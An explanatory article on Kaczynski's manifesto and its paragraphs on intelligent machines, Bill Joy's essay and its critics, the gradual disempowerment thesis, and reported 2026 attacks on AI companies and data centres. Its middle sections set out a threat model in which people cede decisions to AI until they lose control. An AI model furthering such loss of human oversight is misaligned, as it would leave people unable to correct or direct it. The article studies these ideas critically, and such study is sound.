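# Kaczynski's manifesto, Bill Joy's essay and fears of anti-AI violence

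## What did Kaczynski's manifesto argue, and what did it say about intelligent machines?

Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), better known as the Unabomber manifesto, argues against modern technology in about 35,000 words and 232 numbered paragraphs. Kaczynski wrote it under the name FC and got it published by threatening another bombing.

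A handful of the manifesto's paragraphs concern artificial intelligence (AI). In them, Kaczynski asks what would become of people if machines could do everything better than they can. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted his answer in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Since a series of attacks in April 2026, commentators have also cited Kaczynski himself when warning that opposition to AI may turn violent.

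### The bombings and the publication

Kaczynski resigned as an assistant professor at Berkeley and went to live alone in a cabin in the Montana woods. He mailed bombs to scientists and to people who ran technology businesses. The FBI named the unknown bomber after his early targets, which were universities and airlines.

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent the manifesto to two newspapers. He offered to stop the killing if one of them published it, and threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" if neither did. *The Washington Post* printed the whole text as a separate section on 19 September 1995. *The New York Times* reported that day that Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI had asked for publication.

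Investigators hoped that some reader would recognise the manifesto's style. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, thought she recognised it. David compared the text with old letters, found the same mannerisms and went to the FBI. Agents found another match in paragraph 185, where Kaczynski writes that you can't "eat your cake and have it too", reversing the usual order. They arrested him in April 1996. In 1998 he accepted a plea bargain with a life sentence, after his lawyers had planned an insanity defence against his wishes. He died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

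The lawyers' plan left doubt about whether the manifesto deserves to be read as an argument. For *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Sean Fleming (2024) examined archives of Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters. Kaczynski had sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but Fleming saw little evidence of psychosis or delusions. He treats Kaczynski as a political actor whose beliefs were no more delusional than any other radical ideology. The manifesto supports this view, since it is orderly, Kaczynski raises objections to his own claims, and near the end he concedes that some of his statements may be "flatly false".

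### The argument against industrial society

Kaczynski opens with a long attack on "leftism", which he regards as a symptom of a deeper psychological problem. He claims that humans have a need, probably biological, for the "power process" of having a goal, working for it, and reaching it at least some of the time. He adds that most people also need autonomy, which means directing the effort themselves or in a group small enough for each member to matter.

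Kaczynski argues that getting food and shelter used to meet this need. Industrial society now supplies both in return for obedience at work, so getting them takes little effort. Other things that people want, above all security, have moved out of reach, because an individual can do almost nothing about a nuclear accident, pesticide in food or an executive's decision to close a plant. He thinks people have little left to pursue between the trivially easy and the impossible except artificial goals, which they adopt for the sake of having a goal. He calls this pursuit a surrogate activity. His example is Emperor Hirohito, who took up marine biology but would never have missed it, Kaczynski says, if he had needed to get his food through varied and interesting work. Kaczynski puts most science in the same class, so he expects scientists to carry on whatever the consequences.

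Kaczynski defines freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process without interference or supervision, especially from a large organisation. This definition allows him to call a healthy, prosperous person with full constitutional rights unfree, and it means that no gain in comfort can answer his argument.

Little of this was original. In a separate 2021 study, Fleming traced the manifesto mainly to three authors. Kaczynski took much of his view of technology from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote *The Technological Society*. The two corresponded, though Ellul, as Mosaic points out, never became an anti-technology radical. "Surrogate activity" closely follows an idea of the zoologist Desmond Morris, and the power process combines Morris's ideas with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when effort never makes a difference.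 Environmentalism contributed less than many commentators assumed in the 1990s. Fleming finds one real debt, the ideal of "wild nature", which Kaczynski adapted from the historian Roderick Nash. He classes Kaczynski's motives as anti-technological rather than ecological.

Kaczynski argues that society can't keep the useful technologies and drop the harmful ones, because modern technology is a single system. Advanced medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computing and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. He adds that each step looks harmless when it comes. The first cars took nothing away from people who preferred to walk, but cities then spread out around the car until most people could no longer reach work or shops on foot. In a note, he compares this to a chess player taking advice from a grandmaster: each suggested move helps, but if the grandmaster supplies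 all of them, the player is no longer playing the game himself.

Kaczynski concludes that reform must fail. A small change to a long historical trend soon wears off, as clean-ups of political corruption do. A change large enough to last would alter the whole society unpredictably, and reformers would retreat once they saw the disruption. More shrewdly, he adds that researchers work towards rewards, while people who resist a technology work only to prevent something and tend to relax after a victory. Still, he describes his principles of history as rules of thumb with exceptions, so they can support the claim that restraining a technology is hard, but not his claim that it is hopeless.

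Kaczynski thinks revolution would be easier than reform, because people make great sacrifices for a new world but few for a restriction on genetic engineering. In paragraph 166, he tells revolutionaries to increase the stresses within industrial society until it weakens, and to spread an ideology that will make sure nobody rebuilds it. He writes that "the factories should be destroyed, technical books burned, etc."

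Kaczynski acknowledges in paragraph 167 that many people will die if the industrial system breaks down suddenly, since the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He adds that even a gradual breakdown would probably be chaotic and cause much suffering. He offers three defences. The first is that revolutionaries can succeed only if the system is already in serious trouble, and that a collapse now would do less damage than the larger one that would follow later. The second is that freedom and dignity matter more to "many of us" than a long life. The third is that the survival of industrial society might cause as much suffering as its end. The first defence applies only if the collapse was coming anyway, which Kaczynski elsewhere leaves open. In the second, he uses a preference that some people have about their own lives to decide the fate of many others.

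### Intelligent machines: paragraphs 171 to 179

In paragraph 171, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives its troubles and comes to run smoothly. He then supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Organised systems of machines would then do all the work. Either people would let the machines make all their own decisions, or people would keep control.

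Kaczynski argues that if machines make the decisions, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race will be at their mercy. He suggests that people would let machines make one decision after another because the results were better, not that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. Meanwhile, society would grow more complicated, until the decisions needed to keep it running were beyond human intelligence. People could still turn the machines off, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

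As in the examples of the car and the grandmaster, each step is sensible, and the loss appears only when the steps are taken together. The argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine or a villain, which probably explains why the passage has lasted better than the rest of the manifesto. It is weak where Kaczynski infers helplessness from dependence. People depend on power grids and courts but still change how these work. Kaczynski relies on his earlier claim that reform always fails, and gives no separate reason why a society could not reserve certain decisions for people or keep the ability to replace its machines one at a time.

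Paragraph 174 considers the other case, where people keep control of the machines. An ordinary person might still control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. Kaczynski says this is already so, but that the elite will have better techniques for controlling everyone else and will no longer need their labour. A ruthless elite might kill the masses. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after them instead, with good food, healthy upbringings, a hobby for everyone and "treatment" for the dissatisfied. Kaczynski accepts that people living this way might be happy, but says they would have the status of domestic animals.

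That last possibility shows that his complaint is very different from a worry about safety. He rejects the outcome even though the machines stay under human control and nobody goes hungry, because it leaves no room for the power process.

In paragraph 175, Kaczynski considers what happens if AI does not succeed. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, and a growing number of people cannot reach the level of training they need to be employable. Those who keep their jobs need ever more training and must be ever more docile, "more and more like cells of a giant organism". In paragraph 176, he considers a mixed outcome in which machines do the important work while people shine one another's shoes, drive one another in taxis and wait on one another. He finds this "thoroughly contemptible" and expects many to turn to drugs, crime or hate groups.

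Kaczynski admits in paragraph 177 that these scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities, but says he can see no plausible one that is more palatable. He predicts that within 40 to 100 years, if the system lasts, people will depend on large organisations more than ever, and others will have engineered much of their physical and mental make-up. Over some centuries, he expects genetic engineering to transform the species completely. He therefore concludes in paragraph 179 that it would be better "to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences."

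Kaczynski's conclusion therefore does not depend on AI. Even if he had been certain in 1995 that intelligent machines were impossible, he would have called for the same revolution because of propaganda, psychiatric drugs, genetic engineering and the unemployment described in paragraph 175. Likewise, a reader can accept paragraph 173 without accepting the other 231 paragraphs.

### The call for revolution and the reason for killing

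The manifesto does not argue that the revolution requires bombs. In paragraph 4, Kaczynski writes that the revolution "may or may not" use violence and may take decades, and he repeats the point in paragraph 193. In a note, he calls it remotely conceivable that a change of attitudes could dissolve industrial society almost painlessly, though he thinks conflict and disaster are much more likely.

Kaczynski gives his reason for killing in paragraph 96, in a discussion of press freedom. He argues that if FC had simply submitted the essay, publishers would probably have rejected it, and any readers would soon have forgotten it amid all the other material in the media. To make a lasting impression, he writes, "we've had to kill people." He doesn't explain here why wanting attention would justify murder.

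The reason Kaczynski gave in paragraph 96 was not his first. In a journal entry of April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything. Prosecutors quoted this to argue that the ideology was a cover. Fleming replies with the rest of the entry, in which Kaczynski wants revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming thinks that both revenge and ideology motivated him, but that only the ideology explains his choice of victims. That seems right, but it makes paragraph 96 look like a justification that Kaczynski found later.

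In prison, Kaczynski published the collection *Technological Slavery* and then a harsher book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). In the second book he argues that no society can steer its own development, because none can predict it, and that competition eliminates any group that limits its own use of technology. He says a small, committed organisation should wait for a crisis and then bring the system down without scruples, even at the risk of nuclear war. He offers early Christian martyrs and Al Qaeda as models of commitment.

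### Moen's objections

Few philosophers have examined Kaczynski's arguments closely. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Ole Martin Moen (2019) reconstructs the main argument from the manifesto and Kaczynski's 2016 book, and finds that it depends on standards of value that Kaczynski never states or defends.

Moen's main evidence is the way Kaczynski weighs harms. Kaczynski admits that hunter-gatherers are powerless against disease, but says they can accept it stoically as part of the nature of things. Modern people feel humiliated and angry, he says, because the threats they face are imposed by other people. Moen asks why modern people could not be stoical too, since whether someone is to blame for a misfortune is a separate question from how bad it makes a life. Kaczynski worries that people now depend on power stations that may fail, but gives no weight to their earlier dependence on rains that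 might fail. He also says that bureaucracies oppress people, but seems to assume that tribes did not.

This way of counting harms leaves out the benefits of technology. Moen mentions benefits such as vaccines, sewers, fertiliser and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He overstates slightly when he says that Kaczynski considers only negative effects, since the second sentence of the manifesto acknowledges that people in rich countries live longer. But Kaczynski then gives this fact almost no weight, which is Moen's main point.

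Moen also criticizes Kaczynski for saying that the freedom to leave for the wild is worthless because society grants it. This criticism is less secure, because Kaczynski makes that remark in paragraph 76 about proposals that society should give people opportunities to exercise the power process. When he discusses leaving for the wild in paragraph 73, he makes the practical objection that very little wild country remains.

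Moen argues that the case for violence fails at two points. First, the plan is hardly feasible. To prevent recovery, revolutionaries would have to destroy every advanced library and every computer holding scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would also have to do this everywhere at about the same time, since by Kaczynski's own reasoning any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the rest. Second, Kaczynski can dismiss this problem only because of his unstated premise that industrial life contains almost nothing of value. On that premise, a revolt resembles an escape from a concentration camp, worth trying whatever the losses or the odds. If the benefits of technology count for something, there is a great deal to lose, and terrorism is no longer justified.

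Moen also objects that Kaczynski contradicts himself about the future. Kaczynski insists that societies cannot predict their own development, yet he is confident that every technological future ends in extinction or in something like *Brave New World*. Moen greatly compresses the scenarios in paragraphs 174 to 176, but the objection also holds against paragraph 177. If nobody can guess what intelligent machines would do, Kaczynski cannot rule out a good outcome.

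Moen still agrees with Kaczynski that people cannot foresee the effects of new technologies, and that rivals have reason to adopt them before anyone can regulate them. He points out that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour using technology to enhance human beings, share these worries. Their remedies include research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), stronger institutions and international cooperation. Kaczynski had rejected such measures in paragraph 133, arguing that every social arrangement eventually breaks down while the technology remains. As evidence, he cited the weakening of environmental legislation in the few years before he wrote.

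## How did Bill Joy use the manifesto, and how has it been used in arguments about AI since?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought Kaczynski's passage on intelligent machines to readers who had probably never opened the manifesto. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he looks forward to people merging with robots and living almost forever, he quoted paragraphs 172 to 174 under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named Kaczynski only on the next page. Molly, a character in the book, objects to having a confessed murderer as a spokesman. Kurzweil answers that he condemns the tactics, but that violence also makes some people suspect the cause has some merit.

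Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in autumn 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, says the passage from Kaczynski's manifesto troubled him most. He reprinted it in *Wired* and, like Kurzweil, named its author only afterwards. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", yet he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing friends the book and watching their faces as they found out who had written the passage.

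Joy's excerpt leaves out the call for revolution six paragraphs before it and the call to bring the system down five paragraphs after it. The only part of the larger argument it includes is a mention of people's need for "the power process", which readers of *Wired* had no way of recognising as the basis of Kaczynski's case against industrial society.

In *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, The Register complained at the time that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski extract and ignored Joy's thesis. The complaint was fair, because most of Joy's essay is about a different danger from the one in the extract.

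### Joy's case for relinquishment

Kaczynski describes people drifting into dependence on machines, while Joy worries mainly about things that copy themselves. Joy writes that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He groups together genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because each might produce something that multiplies without further human help.

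Joy also thinks the new technologies could let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction, because knowledge alone would be enough. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. He thinks a laboratory accident with the new technologies could be just as destructive. He recalls a Frank Herbert novel in which a bereaved molecular biologist releases a plague, and remarks that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Because companies were developing these technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, he saw little prospect that anyone would slow down unprompted.

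Joy considers and rejects two ways out. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the emigrants anyway. Defensive shields would be ready too late or be too dangerous. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down rogue replicators, but Joy objects that it might attack the biosphere itself.

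Joy is left with what he calls relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cites as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning was that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm America's enemies. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy wants verification at laboratories and online, new intellectual property protection so that companies can be open, and an ethical oath that would commit scientists to blow the whistle.

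The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent for relinquishment than Joy suggests. Those weapons had no civilian market, whereas Joy admits that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cannot be separated into military and commercial uses, and that verification would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to copy. Relinquishment also would not solve the problem described in paragraph 173 of the manifesto, part of the passage Joy started from. Inspectors can look for a forbidden laboratory, but the people in that paragraph lose control through ordinary, lawful use of machines that work well.

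Still, the convention is evidence against Kaczynski's view, since governments renounced a class of weapon but kept microbiology. Kaczynski regards technology as a single system, so he thinks people who keep any of it can give up only token amounts. In the text The Washington Post (1995) printed, he compares humanity to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine who tells himself that one small drink will do no harm. Joy proposes moderation, and he thinks the Industrial Revolution has improved everyone's life immeasurably.

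In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski (2010) cites Joy in turn, listing him with the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as proof that fear of technological disaster is not eccentric. He then repeats his claim that only the collapse of technological civilisation can avert the disaster, and argues that conventionally published writers are too timid to say so.

Feral House, the publisher of that collection, printed Joy's words in the opening pages as a sign of his "regard" for Kaczynski's writing. It dropped Joy's sentence calling Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, without marking the omission. It also replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]", so Joy appears to commend Kaczynski's writing as a whole. Kaczynski writes in a note that he had no control over the book's promotion.

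### The replies of Kurzweil, Brown and Duguid

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them fanciful. But *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argues that Joy's remedy is too broad. Kurzweil says that miniaturisation in every industry leads to nanotechnology, so there is no single project to stop. He argues that a ban on the whole field would deprive patients of treatments and push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

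He prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against building anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example is a design in which each replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so it cannot multiply once someone cuts it off. He would add regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance. He offers computer viruses as a test case, and estimates that they do damage worth far less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He expects the reply that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and says that societies would respond far more intensely to a replicator that did.

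Kurzweil also repeats a device he used in 1999. He quotes "one observer" on how modern technology forms a single system whose good and bad parts can't be separated, then reveals that the observer is Kaczynski. He accepts the claim and disagrees only about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Kurzweil and Kaczynski therefore share a premise against Joy, though Kaczynski concludes from it that all modern technology must be abandoned, while Kurzweil concludes that whole fields must be kept. But Kurzweil can't hold the premise very strictly. If engineers can give up free-living replicators and keep the rest of nanotechnology, some of the bad parts can be separated from the good. How much can be separated is a practical question, and Joy, who writes of relinquishing "certain" technologies, never says exactly which ones.

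John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left society out of his account. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) compare his essay with 1950s forecasts that every home would have a nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed that technology. Brown and Duguid accuse futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. They also point to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food, and argue that such warnings can prompt the action that proves them wrong.

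In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid argue that nothing replicates in isolation. A virus that is too efficient destroys the environment it needs by killing its host, and artificial replicators would at first survive only in carefully controlled conditions. People can also change the conditions replicators need, as they did with sanitary codes. Brown and Duguid warn that exaggerating threats does harm too, as when Malthus's arithmetic helped justify the repressive Poor Laws.

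This is a better answer to Kaczynski than to Joy, because it gives cases in which people restrained a technology, which Kaczynski says they can't do for long. Joy could reply that people restrained those technologies because somebody raised the alarm, as he was doing. The cases also show that the public does not reliably resist the most dangerous technologies. A 1974 forecast put the number of nuclear plants in the United States at about 4,000 by the end of the century. The country had about 100 by then, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

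### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy's expectations about computing have held up best. He predicted that by 2030 manufacturers would produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot would then be possible. A single chip for training AI already does roughly a million times as many operations a second as a personal computer did in 2000, counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. AI systems converse, write software and prove new theorems. Joy was also right that competing companies would drive the work, and no treaty obliges anyone to give it up.

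Joy's forecasts for nanotechnology failed. He thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, and that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within ten. Nobody has built such an assembler, and the gains in computing came from silicon chips. Nobody has built a self-replicating robot species either. No known attacker has released an engineered plague, though this doesn't refute Joy, because his claim was about what small groups would become able to do.

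Joy also misjudged where the danger of AI lay. He wrote that replication inside computers could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, so he feared only robots with bodies, whereas much of the present concern is about software.

Brown and Duguid also have a mixed record. They rightly expected useful nanotechnology of this kind to be decades away. But they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and that robots' inability to learn would keep common sense out of reach for a long time. In support, they cited a 2000 conference at MIT where experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Progress in machine learning has since made that part of their case outdated. Their argument about social restraint still stands because it does not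 assume that machines will remain unintelligent.

### Kaczynski as embarrassment and as prophet

Since Kaczynski's death in June 2023, writers on both sides of the argument about AI have used him to support their case. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, marked his death by describing his AI scenarios and said they would sound familiar to anyone following current worries. It linked him with "AI doomerism" and said that taking his views on AI seriously was dangerous.

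The newsletter does give reasons. It says that employment has reached record levels since 1995, although Kaczynski expected a growing surplus of workers, and that heavy regulation would make it more likely that a small elite controls AI. The employment figures count against paragraph 175, which assumes that AI fails, but not against paragraphs 172 to 174, which assume that it succeeds. The point about regulation is serious, but it doesn't depend on anything Kaczynski wrote.

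Knowing who wrote an argument doesn't tell us whether its premises are true or its conclusion follows. Readers can assess paragraph 173 without trusting Kaczynski, by checking whether people hand decisions to machines that decide better than they do, and whether they could take those decisions back. Authorship matters more when a writer asks to be believed on his own judgement, as when Kaczynski reports in paragraph 177 that he can imagine no more palatable future. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen warns against assuming that ideas are worthless because they motivate violence, but grants that discussing them risks making violence an effective way to spread them, which is a reason to be careful about publicity. Similarly, when RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) brings up the Unabomber in an attack on "AI doom rhetoric", the complaint is about what such warnings may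 lead people to do, not whether they are correct.

Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* credits Kaczynski's manifesto with "scarily accurate predictions". Its guest, the economist Samuel Hammond, is more careful. He finds Kaczynski prescient about the risks but wrong to think that society could force itself backwards, since people still have many choices about how to design technology. The philosopher David Skrbina, who wrote the introduction to *Technological Slavery*, calls Kaczynski "a revolutionary for our times" but does not endorse his calls for violence. Skrbina argues that evolution fitted people to a primitive life. He calculates that if the two million years of human existence were the life of a 50-year-old, farming and cities would take up only the last three months.

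"Prophet" is a poor description of Kaczynski, because his passage on AI supposed rather than predicted that intelligent machines would come. Progress in AI has made that supposition more pressing but has not confirmed the conclusions he drew from it. He did forecast growing dependence on large organisations, but that forecast cannot be judged before 2035.

### The dependence passage and gradual disempowerment

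Singularity Weblog's *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* suggests, more modestly, that Kaczynski stated an early version of the worry that people will lose control of AI. He was not the first to raise it. Pessimists Archive tentatively traces his image of people as domestic animals to Samuel Butler's 1863 essay on machines. Kaczynski's version still closely resembles one recent argument.

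*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take power. In its account, as in paragraph 173 of the manifesto, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better and faster, until the work is too quick and complicated for anyone to oversee. The paper adds that a company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, a competitive pressure that paragraph 173 doesn't mention.

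They also explain how dependence on machines could lead to helplessness, a step Kaczynski skipped, by examining how institutions depend on people. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes the replacement harder to resist. This explains why a society might fail to reserve some decisions for itself even if most people wanted it to. Kaczynski had part of this idea in paragraph 174, where the masses become "superfluous", but he used it only to explain what a human elite might do to them.

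The evidence also differs. Kaczynski reasons from a supposition and from examples such as the car. Kulveit and colleagues draw on economics and political history: consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers extended schooling and political rights. These facts support their account of how things work now better than they support the forecast, because labour kept its share through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in all areas. If it does, the historical record offers little reassurance, but much of their argument depends on that assumption.

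*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that such scenarios also assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. Kaczynski makes the same assumption openly in paragraph 171. Brown and Duguid's objection to Joy applies here too, since people who are losing their jobs and influence may disrupt the process long before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues' account of how economic, political and cultural losses reinforce one another is a partial answer, but it explains why resistance would be difficult without showing that it would fail.

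Kulveit and colleagues differ most sharply from Kaczynski over whether today's institutions deserve saving. Like him, they compare people in the worst case to farm animals, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. But they regard today's institutions as broadly responsive to what people want, and they hope to keep them that way by measuring how much influence people are losing and finding ways to protect it. Kaczynski thought those institutions had already destroyed freedom and wanted them smashed. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They treat this as a reason to start the research, whereas Kaczynski would have taken it as proof that reform is hopeless.

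## What violence has there been against AI companies, their leaders and data centres?

A few opponents of AI have committed arson, fired guns or made threats. No known attack motivated specifically by AI has killed anyone. The most serious was the attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. Most other incidents damaged property, and AI was often only one of several grievances.

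### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and set an outside gate on fire. The authorities allege that less than an hour later the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Security staff stopped him, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was hurt. Newsday (2026) reported nearly four weeks later that officials still hadn't said whether Altman had been at home.

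The evidence for a motive comes mainly from a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes it. The first part was titled "Your Last Warning" and carried Moreno-Gama's name. Prosecutors say he argued against AI in it, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived "by some miracle", he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama emailed a version to his former college the same day.

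Court filings also quote him warning of humanity's "impending extinction". He had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, according to the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano (2026) in *War Against Technology*. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (San Francisco District Attorney, 2026) lists the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder, arson of the gate, attempted arson of an occupied building and several offences involving an incendiary device. They carry between 19 years and life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries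 up to ten. Federal law counts incendiary bombs as firearms.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She says he was in a mental health crisis, did not want to harm anyone and had previously campaigned for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. His parents say he had never harmed anyone and that his mental health problems had begun only recently. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in custody. Courthouse News reported that the judge cited the "lengthy" time the defendant had spent preparing.

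In public, the two sides have argued less about who threw the device than about what he intended. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person in a psychotic state may still act on a fear he held when he was well. But if the defence is right, the document is poor evidence of what a belief that AI could cause human extinction leads people to do.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. In June the police were considering whether he had an accomplice. Maxwell (2026) says in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that the police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

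The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not pursuing it for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). They now described his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Neither case had reached trial by then, so the prosecution's account of his plan was still an allegation.

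Later gunfire at the same house is much harder to classify, because the address alone doesn't show that whoever fired had anything against AI. Without evidence of a motive, the shots should not be counted as an anti-AI attack.

### The disappearance of a Stop AI founder

Five months before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place because, according to Fortune (2026), a man had threatened to attack employees there. The alarm concerned Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a small Oakland group that wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do. Police had arrested some of the group's members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, a nonviolent offence.

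Kirchner had fallen out with the group. One of its leaders says Kirchner punched him in a dispute about the organisation, and remembers him saying "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." The recollection comes from an Atlantic article quoted at length in the forum post *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Members phoned the police with their concerns, but the call led to no action. The group expelled Kirchner. When he missed a court hearing about one of the door-blocking protests, members went to his apartment and found it unlocked and empty. They warned the police again, and also warned OpenAI.

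Campaigners against AI reported Kirchner, one of their own founders, because they thought he might become violent. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

### Gunfire over a data centre

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis. There was a note against data centres, and Lubrano says the shooting was reportedly linked to tensions over a planned data-centre project.

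Grievances about a data centre's size or its demand for water and power have little to do with fears that machines will escape human control and cause extinction. Some of these complaints are well founded. Fortune notes that data centres have hurt local water supplies in some places. An attacker who fears superhuman AI would look for the people building it, whereas a dispute over a site puts local politicians at risk, and they have far less protection than the head of OpenAI.

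### Opposition to technology as a whole

In the case closest to Kaczynski's ideas, police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on 3 April 2026 for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano says the man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, on which he allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions and shared instructions for making weapons. He was an anarcho-primitivist, meaning he regarded civilisation as oppressive and wanted a return to life before industry. AI would be only a small part of what such a person opposes. The follower count doesn't show how many people wanted violence, since people follow accounts about nature for many reasons.

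People with similar views have killed before. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild killed a nanotechnology scientist, according to Lubrano. The group, which he classes as eco-extremist, later operated across Central and South America and claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. One was a parcel bomb delivered in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, who ran the Chilean mining company Codelco. In Italy in 2012, the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the head of a nuclear engineering group.

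The killing in Mexico is the nearest precedent for the murder of an AI researcher. The victim worked on a technology that was then new and widely discussed, and Joy's essay shows that people already feared it could cause a catastrophe. The killing also shows that researchers can be attacked even when they are not famous and their technology has not yet changed many people's lives.

### Sabotage with several motives

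European anarchists have caused far more disruption than anyone acting alone. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris. The cell accused the owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide through its work with companies that develop AI for the war in Gaza and for border control. In early January 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group", claimed responsibility and said its targets were the fossil fuel industry and the data centres that AI requires.

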